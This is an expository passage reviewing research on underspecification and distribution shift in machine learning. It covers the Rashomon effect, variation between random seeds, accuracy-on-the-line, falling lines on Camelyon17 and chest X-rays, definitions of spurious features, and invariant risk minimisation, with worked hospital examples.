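Statisticians recognised the problem long before D'Amour and colleagues named it. In a 2001 essay on the two cultures of statistical modelling, Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. As *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) recounts, he called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Researchers now use "Rashomon set" as another name for the near-optimal set, the models in a given class whose error is close to the lowest possible. D'Amour realised only after finishing the underspecification study that Breiman's essay contained a small version of the same experiment.

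Breiman was mainly concerned with interpretation. If two equally accurate models rank the causes of a disease differently, an analyst who has seen only one of them may report its ranking as a fact about the disease. D'Amour and colleagues extended the concern to systems that nobody intends to interpret, because a model's hidden rule also affects how it behaves on new data. They argue that the problem has grown as models have become more accurate, because the gains came from much larger families of models, which contain many more ways to score well.

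Predictive multiplicity is a related problem, in which equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person. It can occur without a new hospital or any other distribution shift. On average, two of McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies disagreed on 6.9% of ordinary MNLI examples, though the accuracies of all the copies were within 1.2 points of each other. If lenders used such models to decide on loans, the random seed would determine the outcome for some applicants. *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity* (2024) warns that such decisions can be arbitrary or unjustified.

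Changing the seed may reveal only a small part of the Rashomon set. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (Chak and Anderson, 2026) describes ten networks trained in the usual way on gene activity in breast tumours, and lists the 25 genes each network weighted most heavily. Nine genes appeared on all ten lists, which a biologist might take as evidence that those genes matter. The researchers then trained three more networks, one after another, with a penalty for relying on genes that earlier networks had used. The three lists had no genes in common. The new networks' test accuracies were 82.2%, 78.2% and 80.6%, within the range of the original ten, although the last network did markedly worse on another part of its training objective. Large weights are only a rough sign that a network depends on a gene, but the experiment shows that ten runs can produce similar solutions even when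 different ones are about as accurate.

Having many good models can also be an advantage. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers can search them for one that is also simple or fair without giving up accuracy. The argument mainly concerns noisy data in tables, such as medical or credit records. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) goes further and argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and simplicity disappears when the Rashomon effect is present.

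Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tried something similar with the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients. Their models predicted whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. Clinicians expect that, all else equal, a more advanced stage of cancer will not improve the chance of survival. Two common types of model broke this rule in different ways, although they had learned from the same data. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which factors should only raise or only lower the chance of survival, then built the answers into a model as constraints. The constrained model performed about as well as the unconstrained one.

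This is direct evidence against a structural failure, because good performance did not require the implausible behaviour. Developers can use the same check when every seed produces the same defect. They impose the requirement, retrain the model and see whether its in-distribution score falls. The check works only if developers can state the requirement in advance, and it is easier to write a constraint about cancer stage than one that specifies what pneumonia looks like.

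Breiman suggested averaging many good models. D'Amour reports that averaging often improves results on stress tests, but that when individual models vary widely, the average can do worse than the best of them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, add that averaging may leave the same problem, because there may be many equally good averages to choose from.

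### How much of the spread is sampling noise?

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Two equally good models will score differently on a finite test because they get different borderline cases right. These chance differences are larger on smaller tests, and stress tests often contain fewer cases than ordinary tests. Stress test scores could therefore vary more even if all the models were equally good.

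Chance alone cannot explain the largest effects. If models make their errors independently on each of n cases, chance can produce a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 50/√n percentage points. The pixelated images are altered versions of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, so the limit is 0.22 points, but the observed standard deviation was 2.4 points. For the swapped subjects and objects in HANS, it was 17 points, and the limit would be only 5 points even for a test of 100 sentences.

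The medical results need more care, because they come from few models and smaller groups of patients. D'Amour and colleagues checked them with permutation tests. These tests shuffle the labels that assign cases to groups, such as camera types, and measure how much the models' scores spread within the shuffled groups. If the real group's spread is wider than only a few of the shuffled ones, sampling noise is enough to explain it. The team reports that the spread on the new camera was wider than the ordinary tests would have led them to expect. The size of the effect is much less certain, since a standard deviation estimated from ten models has a standard error of about a quarter of its value.

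Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated luck from real differences on a much larger scale. Jordan measured how often retrained networks got each test image wrong, then calculated how much their test accuracy would vary if errors on different images were independent. Any variation beyond that reflects real differences in quality. In 60,000 training runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.145. The real differences between networks had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points.

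Jordan also split the CIFAR-10 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. This weakens one piece of evidence for underspecification, the low rank correlation between genetic risk scores in two populations. When models barely differ in quality on data like their training data, their ranking there is mostly noise, so it would correlate poorly with a second ranking even if both tests came from the same population. How much the models differ on other kinds of data is better evidence.

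Jordan measured this for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet and found larger real differences on unfamiliar kinds of images.

| Test images | Standard deviation of real accuracy between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own test images | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to match them | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet, a shifted set | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, a shifted set | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, a shifted set | 0.257 points |

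The sceptic is therefore right that most of the spread between seeds on ordinary tests is luck, but wrong about shifted tests. The size of the effect also matters. Jordan estimates that, on ImageNet-Sketch, an average group of 50 runs would include two that differ by more than one percentage point. Few users would notice that difference, but the 17-point standard deviation on swapped subjects and objects would change what the model is good for.

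A network that did well on one shifted test set was hardly more likely to do well on another. Differences between seeds on one set usually explained less than 1% of the variation on another. The exception was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many drawings, and even there the figure was only 14%. A hospital that wants to use a stress test to choose between retrained models would therefore need a test that closely resembles the change it expects.

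### Claims that one model beats another

Differences between seeds also make it harder to show that one method is better than another. Researchers often train a single model with each method and compare the scores. If retraining either model with a different seed could have reversed the order, the comparison is only weak evidence about which method is better.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, estimated how often this might happen in medical imaging. They built on work by Christodoulou and colleagues, who had considered only the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of patients. Even with only that uncertainty included, 86% of the papers on classification had more than a 5% risk that the method they reported as better was no better. Among papers on segmentation (outlining an organ or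 tumour), the figure was 53%.

To account for the random seed when comparing two segmentation methods, Sanchez and colleagues added each method's squared standard deviation between seeds to the squared standard error of the difference between the methods. A larger test reduces the original standard error but not the added terms. If each method varies by one percentage point between seeds, the difference between two single models has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points, however many patients are in the test. A one-point lead would then favor the worse method about one time in four.

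In their simulations, the researchers needed a lead of more than three points to be confident in a claim. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a six-point lead in classification accuracy carried more than a 5% risk of error.

These thresholds may be too strict. Sanchez and colleagues took the one-point figure from earlier studies that retrained models and tested them on 16 to 188 patients. Jordan's results show that much of the variation between seeds on a small test can be due to chance, so the calculation may count some of that chance variation twice. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the risk for large tests, though they expect differences within subgroups of patients to remain substantial.

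A common response is to retrain a model many times and keep the copy with the best score. Whether this works depends on how much the copies really differ. Jordan trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but real differences between copies accounted for only 0.21 points, so choosing the best run would mostly have meant picking a lucky one. For the larger model, real differences accounted for 2.08 of the 2.24 points, so choosing the best run would have produced a better model.

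Unlike a researcher comparing methods, someone who buys a finished model needs to know only how that copy performs on their own patients, because its seed is already fixed. The variation between seeds matters again when the supplier retrains the model for an update.

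## The view that ordinary test accuracy already forecasts performance elsewhere

When researchers compare many models, those that score higher on familiar data usually score higher on unfamiliar data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that for some distribution shifts, a model's in-distribution accuracy was almost enough to calculate its accuracy on the new data. If this pattern held everywhere, two models with the same test score would do equally well on new data, and knowing which features each one used would add little to a forecast. Shortcut learning and underspecification both suggest, by contrast, that a good in-distribution score is weak evidence about how a model will do elsewhere.

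### Thousands of models, one line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models in all. For each shift, they trained models on one population, tested every model on new data from that population and on data from another, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The models differed in design, random seed, training method and amount of training data. Some were large neural networks, and others used much older techniques, such as giving an image the label of the most similar training images.

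Before fitting a line, the researchers apply the probit transform to both accuracies. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a one-point rise removes a larger share of the errors. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 60% to 61% hardly changes them.

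The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for. If R² is 1, every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training images | Images from elsewhere | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a new set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new set collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
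| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is the most impressive because the shift arose in a practical application and the researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which here means a model's accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst. An average over all regions could have hidden a failure in one. The wildlife results are less regular, and pretrained models follow a different line from models trained from scratch.

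Training a model for longer, changing its settings or giving it more data from the same population moved its ordinary test accuracy and its accuracy elsewhere together, along the same line. Training methods designed to help models perform well elsewhere have not clearly done better. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that careful ordinary training matched them.

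Most models do lose accuracy on the new data, but models with equal accuracy on the original test data lose about the same amount. Earlier theory had not predicted this. It showed only that the gap between a model's two accuracies can be no larger than a measure of the distance between the two populations, which still allowed equally good models to differ widely on the new data.

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple setting. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points, and a linear classifier draws a flat boundary between them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their width by γ and pushes the points in a random direction. The probit of a linear classifier's accuracy is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's width, so the first two changes multiply it by α/γ. The random push has little effect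 when the data have many dimensions, because a random direction is then almost certainly nearly parallel to the boundary.

This argument assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. Miller and colleagues note that the linear relationship between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy elsewhere can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A shortcut could break it without an adversary. If every model has learned to use a hospital's ward marker, and that marker changes at the next hospital, then the direction of the shift is related to what the models learned.

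### The slope has to come from the new site

A forecast from the line takes this form:

probit of new accuracy = slope × probit of home accuracy + offset

In the mathematical setting, the slope is α/γ and the offset is close to zero. Both α and γ describe the shift, so nobody can work them out from the original hospital's data. The table shows how large their effect is if the offset is zero.

| Accuracy at home | Forecast if the slope is 1 | If it is 0.7 | If it is 0.4 |
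|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| 95% | 95% | 88% | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Estimating the slope and offset requires testing at least two models on labelled cases from the new site, and several more to see whether a line fits at all. (Other researchers estimate the line without labels, from how often pairs of models agree.) A hospital therefore can't use the line to forecast the accuracy of the first model it considers. The line is more useful for the fifth or sixth model, or for an update to one already in use, because by then the hospital has results from earlier models.

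Choosing between models takes less information than predicting their accuracy, since any rising line keeps them in the same order. A hospital that was sure the line rose could pick the model with the best in-distribution score. Miller and colleagues suggest that developers who have found a line for one shift can reasonably expect to find one for similar shifts, but they say that some shifts have no line.

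### A tissue dataset with no line

The main exception is Camelyon17, a collection of images of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. A model predicts whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and the out-of-distribution test uses a hospital that contributed no training images. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95%.

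The random seed does not fully explain the variation. Miller and colleagues averaged each kind of model over ten training runs, which should cut the variation due to seeds by about two thirds, but the results still varied widely. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relationship. Heavily altering the training images, a common way to make models less sensitive to superficial details, reduced but did not eliminate the variation.

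Part of the variation may come from the test itself. Patches from the same slide look alike, so a model that misreads one is likely to misread many others, and thousands of patches may carry no more information than a much smaller number of independent images. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few images. Accuracy on the new data became more variable, much more so than when they put the copies in the training set instead.

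A second exception supports their mathematical explanation. When they added random noise independently to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

### Why a tight line can coexist with unpredictable retraining

These results can be compatible with the random-seed experiments, in which models with nearly identical test scores behaved differently elsewhere. R² depends on how much the models in a collection differ in accuracy. If some are barely better than guessing and others are nearly perfect, the line can account for almost all the variation even when individual models lie a few points above or below it.

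Ordinary accuracy can predict performance elsewhere across a varied collection of models even when it predicts little among similar ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 whose ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, while their accuracy on pixelated images had one of 2.4. Suppose these copies were part of a large, mixed collection of classifiers in which differences in quality alone produced a standard deviation of 15 points on the pixelated images. If every model also departed from the line relating the two accuracies by 2.4 points on average, R² would be 225/(225 + 5.8), or about 0.97. Among the 50 copies alone, ordinary accuracy would explain less than 1% of the variation, assuming that a one-point difference in it corresponded to about one point on the pixelated images.

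The line can therefore help a hospital choose between an old model that is right 80% of the time and a new one that is right 95% of the time, but it is almost no help in choosing between two models that both score 95%. A buyer comparing finished products is more likely to face the second choice.

How much models with similar test accuracy differ elsewhere depends on the shift. Jordan's retrained ImageNet networks hardly differed in real accuracy on ImageNet-V2, so treating them as interchangeable there would do little harm. But McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT had nearly the same ordinary test accuracy and very different accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped. Even a trend fitted across better and worse models would not predict how well any one copy handles those sentences.

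### Lines that slope downwards

When models plotted by in-distribution accuracy (horizontal axis) and out-of-distribution accuracy (vertical axis) form a vertical line, their in-distribution scores can't show which will do better on other data. A downward-sloping line is worse, because choosing the model with the highest in-distribution score then means choosing the one that does worst on other data.

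The invented two-hospital example shows how this could happen. As a classifier learns to read the lung sign, its accuracy rises at both hospitals until it reaches 90%. Suppose it then follows the ward marker for a growing share of patients. Its accuracy at home climbs from 90% towards 95%, while its accuracy at the new hospital falls from 90% towards 50%. It loses eight points at the new hospital for each point it gains at home. The line therefore rises if the models differ in how well they read the lung sign, and falls if they differ in how much they rely on the marker.

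Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that models with higher accuracy on data from the training hospitals in the Camelyon17 dataset often had lower accuracy at a new hospital. They took ten networks that differed in their pretraining seed, retrained the final layer of each with ten further seeds, and recorded the results after each of ten passes through the training data, which gave 1,000 models. The inverse relationship appeared among the versions of nearly all ten networks. The differences in accuracy at the training hospitals were small, and most of the pattern came from the length of training.

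To cover a wider range, the researchers also trained sets of 24 final layers with a penalty that pushed each layer to use different features. The resulting plots often rose to a peak and then fell, as in the two-hospital example. These models show that a trade-off is possible in the data, but ordinary training would be unlikely to produce most of them, so the 1,000 ordinary models are better evidence of what developers would see in practice.

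An earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues had examined a large collection of datasets and reported no falling lines, meaning plots in which accuracy on new data drops as ordinary test accuracy rises. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the choice of models. When they kept only the models with the full ten passes of training and put all ten networks on one plot, a vertical line replaced the falling ones. Differences between the networks' accuracy at the new hospital were large enough to hide the decline within each network. The researchers then trained standard networks on five other datasets and found falling patterns, to varying degrees, in four.

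Teney and colleagues interpret a vertical line as underspecification, and a falling line as a sign that the training objective conflicts with good performance elsewhere. In the terms introduced earlier, a falling line is a structural failure. They warn that when the line falls, stopping training at the highest in-distribution accuracy, as developers often do, selects a model whose accuracy at the new hospital has already started to drop.

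### Wrong labels can reverse the line

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) deliberately reversed the usual relationship, so that models with higher ordinary test accuracy tended to do worse elsewhere. They used satellite images from the same source as Miller and colleagues, in a version where the region of the world was spuriously correlated with what the image showed. They corrupted each training label with a probability of one half and trained more than 400 models.

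| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relationship between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example because training stopped early | Positive, but weaker |

The relationship between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy elsewhere reversed only when the training data contained both the spurious feature and wrong labels that the model had memorised. To fit a wrongly labelled image, a model has to distinguish it from similar images with correct labels. The features that matter for the task can't separate them, so the model uses irrelevant details. These details do little harm on new data from the same population, but a shift that changes many of them at once can change the model's answer.

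Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. They assume that the shift leaves the relevant features alone, that on average it pushes the irrelevant ones against the classifier's answer, and that the classifier is not too confident. The probability that the shift makes a correct answer wrong is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ increases with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. More training data can make such errors more likely, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulations, adding noisy data raised accuracy on the original distribution but lowered it on the shifted one.

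A noise probability of one half is extreme, and in a similar experiment with coloured digits the line's slope stayed positive when the noise was low. The finding is still useful for forecasting because developers can check for memorised wrong labels before deployment. They know whether their model fits its training data perfectly, and they can have experts relabel a sample to estimate how many labels are wrong.

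### Tests that leave the shortcut working

In the standard collections of out-of-distribution tests, higher ordinary test accuracy has rarely gone with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this is because most of these tests never change the spurious feature's relationship to the answer in a way that would hurt the model, rather than because harmful shortcuts are rare. They audited the leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher ordinary test accuracy also tended to do better out of distribution.

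A spurious feature does harm once it weakens enough, even if it hasn't failed completely. Salaudeen had earlier written in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that the feature's relationship with the label must reverse in the new data or become sufficiently unreliable. In the two-hospital example, the lung sign is right for 90% of patients everywhere. If the ward marker is right for 95% of patients at home and 92% at a third hospital, models that follow it are still more accurate there, and the line still rises. The line turns downwards only if the marker is right for fewer than 90% of patients at the third hospital.

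The chest-tube shortcut, which Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses as an example, is a real case of the same problem. The shortcut would still work in a test at another hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung already have tubes.

Salaudeen and colleagues' argument is a sound criticism of the tests, but it does not show how often deployments resemble the harmful case. According to Stanford HAI, they recommend that researchers prioritize tests without accuracy on the line. That makes sense for studying whether a training method removes shortcuts. But if researchers kept only those tests, they would find in-distribution accuracy to be a poor forecast because they had selected for that result. Miller and colleagues' satellite images reflected a real change of time and place, and the line forecast performance there very well.

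Knowing the cause could also provide information that in-distribution accuracy cannot. If someone knew that a set of models differed mainly in how much they relied on the ward marker, they could check the marker in a sample of the new hospital's patients and work out which way the line would slope, without running any model.

### Searching for the patients on whom the line fails

A line that rises for a whole hospital can still fall for some of its patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to look for such groups. It works in four steps:

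1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Run every model on every case from the new site and record whether its answer is right.
3. Choose a number of cases, then search for the subset of that size on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worst relative to the others.
4. Measure the correlation on that subset again, using models that played no part in the search.

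Because there are too many possible subsets to try them all, the method gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to lower the correlation, with a penalty if their total strays from the chosen subset size. The researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose between versions of the result and 20% for the final measurement.

In the chest X-ray experiment, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections to detect any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from another institution. Accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the new images had a correlation of 0.86 across all the new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the total. The paper's detailed results give slightly different figures, 0.85 and −0.46, which the table below uses. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset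 with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so a few unusually bad ones affect it less.

| Test data | Correlation on all cases | Size of subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
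| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The method does not find a large subset in every dataset. In PACS, where models learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and are tested on sketches, the subset contains only 250 of 3,929 images, and the researchers warn that a subset this small may not be informative. They also report that using ranks leaves their conclusions unchanged, which is true for most of the datasets, but the rank correlation on the subset is positive for PACS and for one of the Camelyon17 hospitals.

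The high overall correlations for Camelyon17 look inconsistent with Miller and colleagues' finding of no linear relationship. The mix of models probably explains much of the difference. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 944 models of many designs, and a few very poor models can produce a correlation near 1 even if the good ones are scattered. The overall rank correlation at hospital 5 is only 0.48.

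### Can a subset chosen afterwards support a forecast?

OODSelect requires a record of which answers were right at the new site, so it can't be used as a warning before anyone has tested models there. A search through tens of thousands of cases might also find a meaningless pattern, and Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks against this.

- **Held-out models.** The correlations in the table come from models that the search had not used. They remained negative for the chest X-rays, though weaker, when the search and the final test used entirely different families of network.
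- **Random subsets.** Random selections of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, so taking a smaller sample does not by itself reverse the line.
- **Difficult cases.** The cases that most models got wrong usually had a correlation near zero when the subset was small. OODSelect had therefore found something other than images that are hard for every model.
- **Balance of diagnoses.** X-rays with no abnormality made up 39% of the selected subset and 38% of the full set, so the search had not simply collected patients with one diagnosis.

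The held-out models are the most convincing check. They show that models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, and that some of these mistakes become more common as in-distribution accuracy rises. The random subsets are a weaker control because choosing them involves no search.

Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A model can be the worst on a large subset of patients even if another model gives a better answer for only a few of them. Suppose that model A is right for 900 of 1,000 patients and model B for 850. Both are right for 800, only A is right for 100, only B is right for 50, and both are wrong for the other 50. Without the 100 patients whom only A gets right,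 B is ahead on the remaining 900, with 850 correct answers against 800. B is now the better model on a subset containing 90% of the patients, but it gives a better answer for only 50 of them, and the choice of model makes no difference for the other 850. None of the checks therefore shows that three quarters of the patients would be better off with a model that is worse on average.

To forecast failures among new patients, a hospital would also need a description of the subset that it could apply to those patients. The researchers found some differences in the X-rays. One category of pleural abnormality, for example, appeared in 68% of the selected cases and 61% of the full set, a difference too small to identify the patients at risk. For photographs in other datasets, they asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, and the descriptions were inconsistent. A stronger test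 would find a subset using half of the new hospital's patients, write down what distinguishes it, and check whether patients in the other half who fit that description also show a falling line.

OODSelect does let a hospital that has a labelled subset make one prediction about new models trained on the same data: those with higher in-distribution accuracy will do worse on the patients in that subset. This may not hold for models trained differently. General-purpose vision-language models, which the researchers had not trained on the X-ray collections, showed a positive correlation of 0.94 on the selected X-rays.

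## The view that failure depends on what changes at the new site

In the invented hospital example, the same classifier, which follows the ward marker, scores 95% at the first hospital, 50% at the new hospital and 92% at the third. Someone who examined it closely at the first hospital could find out that it follows the marker, but not what it would score elsewhere. This is the main argument for the view that no fact about a model alone predicts failure, and that a forecaster has to ask what will be different at the new site.

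### When a feature counts as spurious

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a spurious feature by comparing two populations. They divide the model's input into a core feature and a spurious one, and set two conditions:

- In training, the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks.
- In deployment, once the core feature is known, the spurious feature carries no information about the answer.

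Statisticians call the second condition conditional independence. We can check it in the two-hospital example by looking only at patients whose lung sign points to pneumonia and seeing whether their chance of having it still depends on the marker. The table gives the share of these patients who have pneumonia.

| Hospital | If the marker also points to pneumonia | If the marker points the other way |
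|---|---|---|
| Home (marker right for 95%) | 99% | 32% |
| Third hospital (92%) | 99% | 44% |
| New hospital (50%) | 90% | 90% |
| A hospital where the marker is reversed (5%) | 32% | 99% |

The marker is spurious at the new hospital, where it makes no difference, but not at the third, so nobody can apply the definition without first describing the deployment.

The definition is also too strict. A reversed marker still carries information, so it does not count as spurious, even though a model that followed it would be right for only 5% of patients. Tanaka and colleagues' definition therefore excludes their own illustration of shortcut learning, in which a feature's relationship to the answer reverses. A looser condition, that the feature predicts the answer differently in deployment, would cover both cases.

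The researchers trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a numerical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the candidate solutions' scores, so stretching the scores without changing their order cannot affect which algorithm wins. When the researchers stretched the scores in the test problems, the share of variation that one model explained fell from 0.85 to 0.23, while a model restricted to features that stretching does not affect stayed at 0.45. The researchers could fully describe this deployment because they knew exactly what had changed and that the right answers had not. A hospital rarely has this information about its next group of patients.

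### Other meanings of "spurious"

Many researchers call a correlation spurious without describing a deployment. Bell and Wang (2026) read 287 papers for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and recorded why each one treated a correlation as spurious. Some papers gave more than one reason.

| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold on unseen data | 44% |
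| It is irrelevant to the task | 36% |
| Relying on it causes harm | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 18% |
| It is not causal | 4% |

The last reason is the standard definition in statistics, but it is a poor guide to failure. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet each will keep predicting the other. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word "spurious" because researchers have stretched it to cover features that the answer causes. Most signs of disease are such features. Pneumonia causes the lung sign, so a rule that allowed only causes of pneumonia would discard the best evidence in the X-ray.

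These meanings of "spurious" can conflict. The chest-tube shortcut holds on unseen data wherever most patients have had treatment, but it is irrelevant to finding untreated patients, and relying on it could harm them. Two engineers could agree on every fact about a model that detects the tube and still disagree about whether the tube is a spurious feature.

The first meaning is the useful one for predicting a loss of accuracy. But Bell and Wang found that papers using it rarely specify which populations the correlation should hold in. It can't be all of them, because any correlation fails in some possible population.

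### How much accuracy a model loses

A short formula separates what the forecaster must know about the model from what they must know about the site. Suppose a model follows the marker for a share r of patients and the lung sign for the rest, and that which one it follows is unrelated to which one is right. The marker agrees with the diagnosis in a share q of cases at the original site and q′ at the new site. The lung sign agrees in a share c of cases at both sites.

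accuracy at home = rq + (1 − r)c

accuracy at the new site = rq′ + (1 − r)c

loss of accuracy = r(q − q′)

If r is 0.4, q is 0.95 and q′ is 0.5, the loss is 0.4 × 0.45, or 18 percentage points. If the lung sign is right for 90% of patients, accuracy falls from 92% to 74%. The table gives the loss in points for other values, with q still at 0.95.

| Marker's agreement at the new site (q′) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 1 |
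|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 4.5 | 18 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 36 | 90 |

The shortcut account explains why r may be high, and the underspecification account explains why two copies of a model may have different values of r. Finding q′ requires knowledge of the site. A forecaster who knows that r is 0.4 but nothing about the site can say only that the result will lie between a gain of 2 points and a loss of 38.

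But knowing only the site is no better. If q′ is 0.5 and r is unknown, the loss could be anything from zero to 45 points. So facts about the model are necessary, though rarely enough. They are enough when the model ignores the marker completely, because r is then zero and a change in the marker's reliability can't cause a loss at any site.

The formula assumes that r stays the same, which may not hold at a hospital that prints no ward markers. It also assumes that the lung sign stays equally reliable. If the lung sign's agreement falls from c to c′, the model loses a further (1 − r)(c − c′). A fall from 90% to 80% would add 6 points to the loss of 18, while a model that ignored the marker would lose the full 10 points. Avoiding spurious features therefore protects a model only if its core features are stable.

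### Using several training sites to find stable features

A developer who can't study the new site might still learn from differences between the sites they already have. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels by the landscape. If 80% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another, the variation suggests that grass is an unreliable clue. Developers usually pool and shuffle their data, which discards this information.

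Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) treats the sources as separate "environments" and looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. The researchers tested it on images of handwritten digits, which a model had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels, then coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched the label more often in some environments than in others.

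| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with the label | 80% | 90% | 10% |

A model that relies on colour classifies about 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images correctly. In the formula, r is 1 and the loss is 75 points. IRM should reject colour, because the estimated chance that a red digit has a given label is 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other. Shape gives the same estimate in both. In practice, IRM adds a penalty to the training error whenever rescaling the model's output would reduce its error in one of the environments.

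The method replaces knowledge of the new site with assumptions about it. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the average answer, given its direct causes, is the same everywhere and that random variation around it stays within limits, while everything else may change by any amount. They show that, under these conditions, the predictor with the best worst-case performance uses only the direct causes.

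They also need training environments that differ in the right ways. If the ward marker is right for 95% of patients at both training hospitals, the training data give IRM no basis for rejecting it, even if it fails at the third. For linear models, the researchers proved that IRM finds the stable relationship if there are enough environments and they differ sufficiently. The number their proof requires grows with the number of parameters, although two were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear models such as neural networks.

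Rosenfeld and colleagues studied how IRM performs with unlimited data from each environment. They found that, for linear models, it succeeds only when there are more training environments than dimensions of unstable features. If hospitals' images varied in 20 independent incidental ways, a developer would need data from at least 21 hospitals. With fewer, the solution relies on unstable features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the ideal one.

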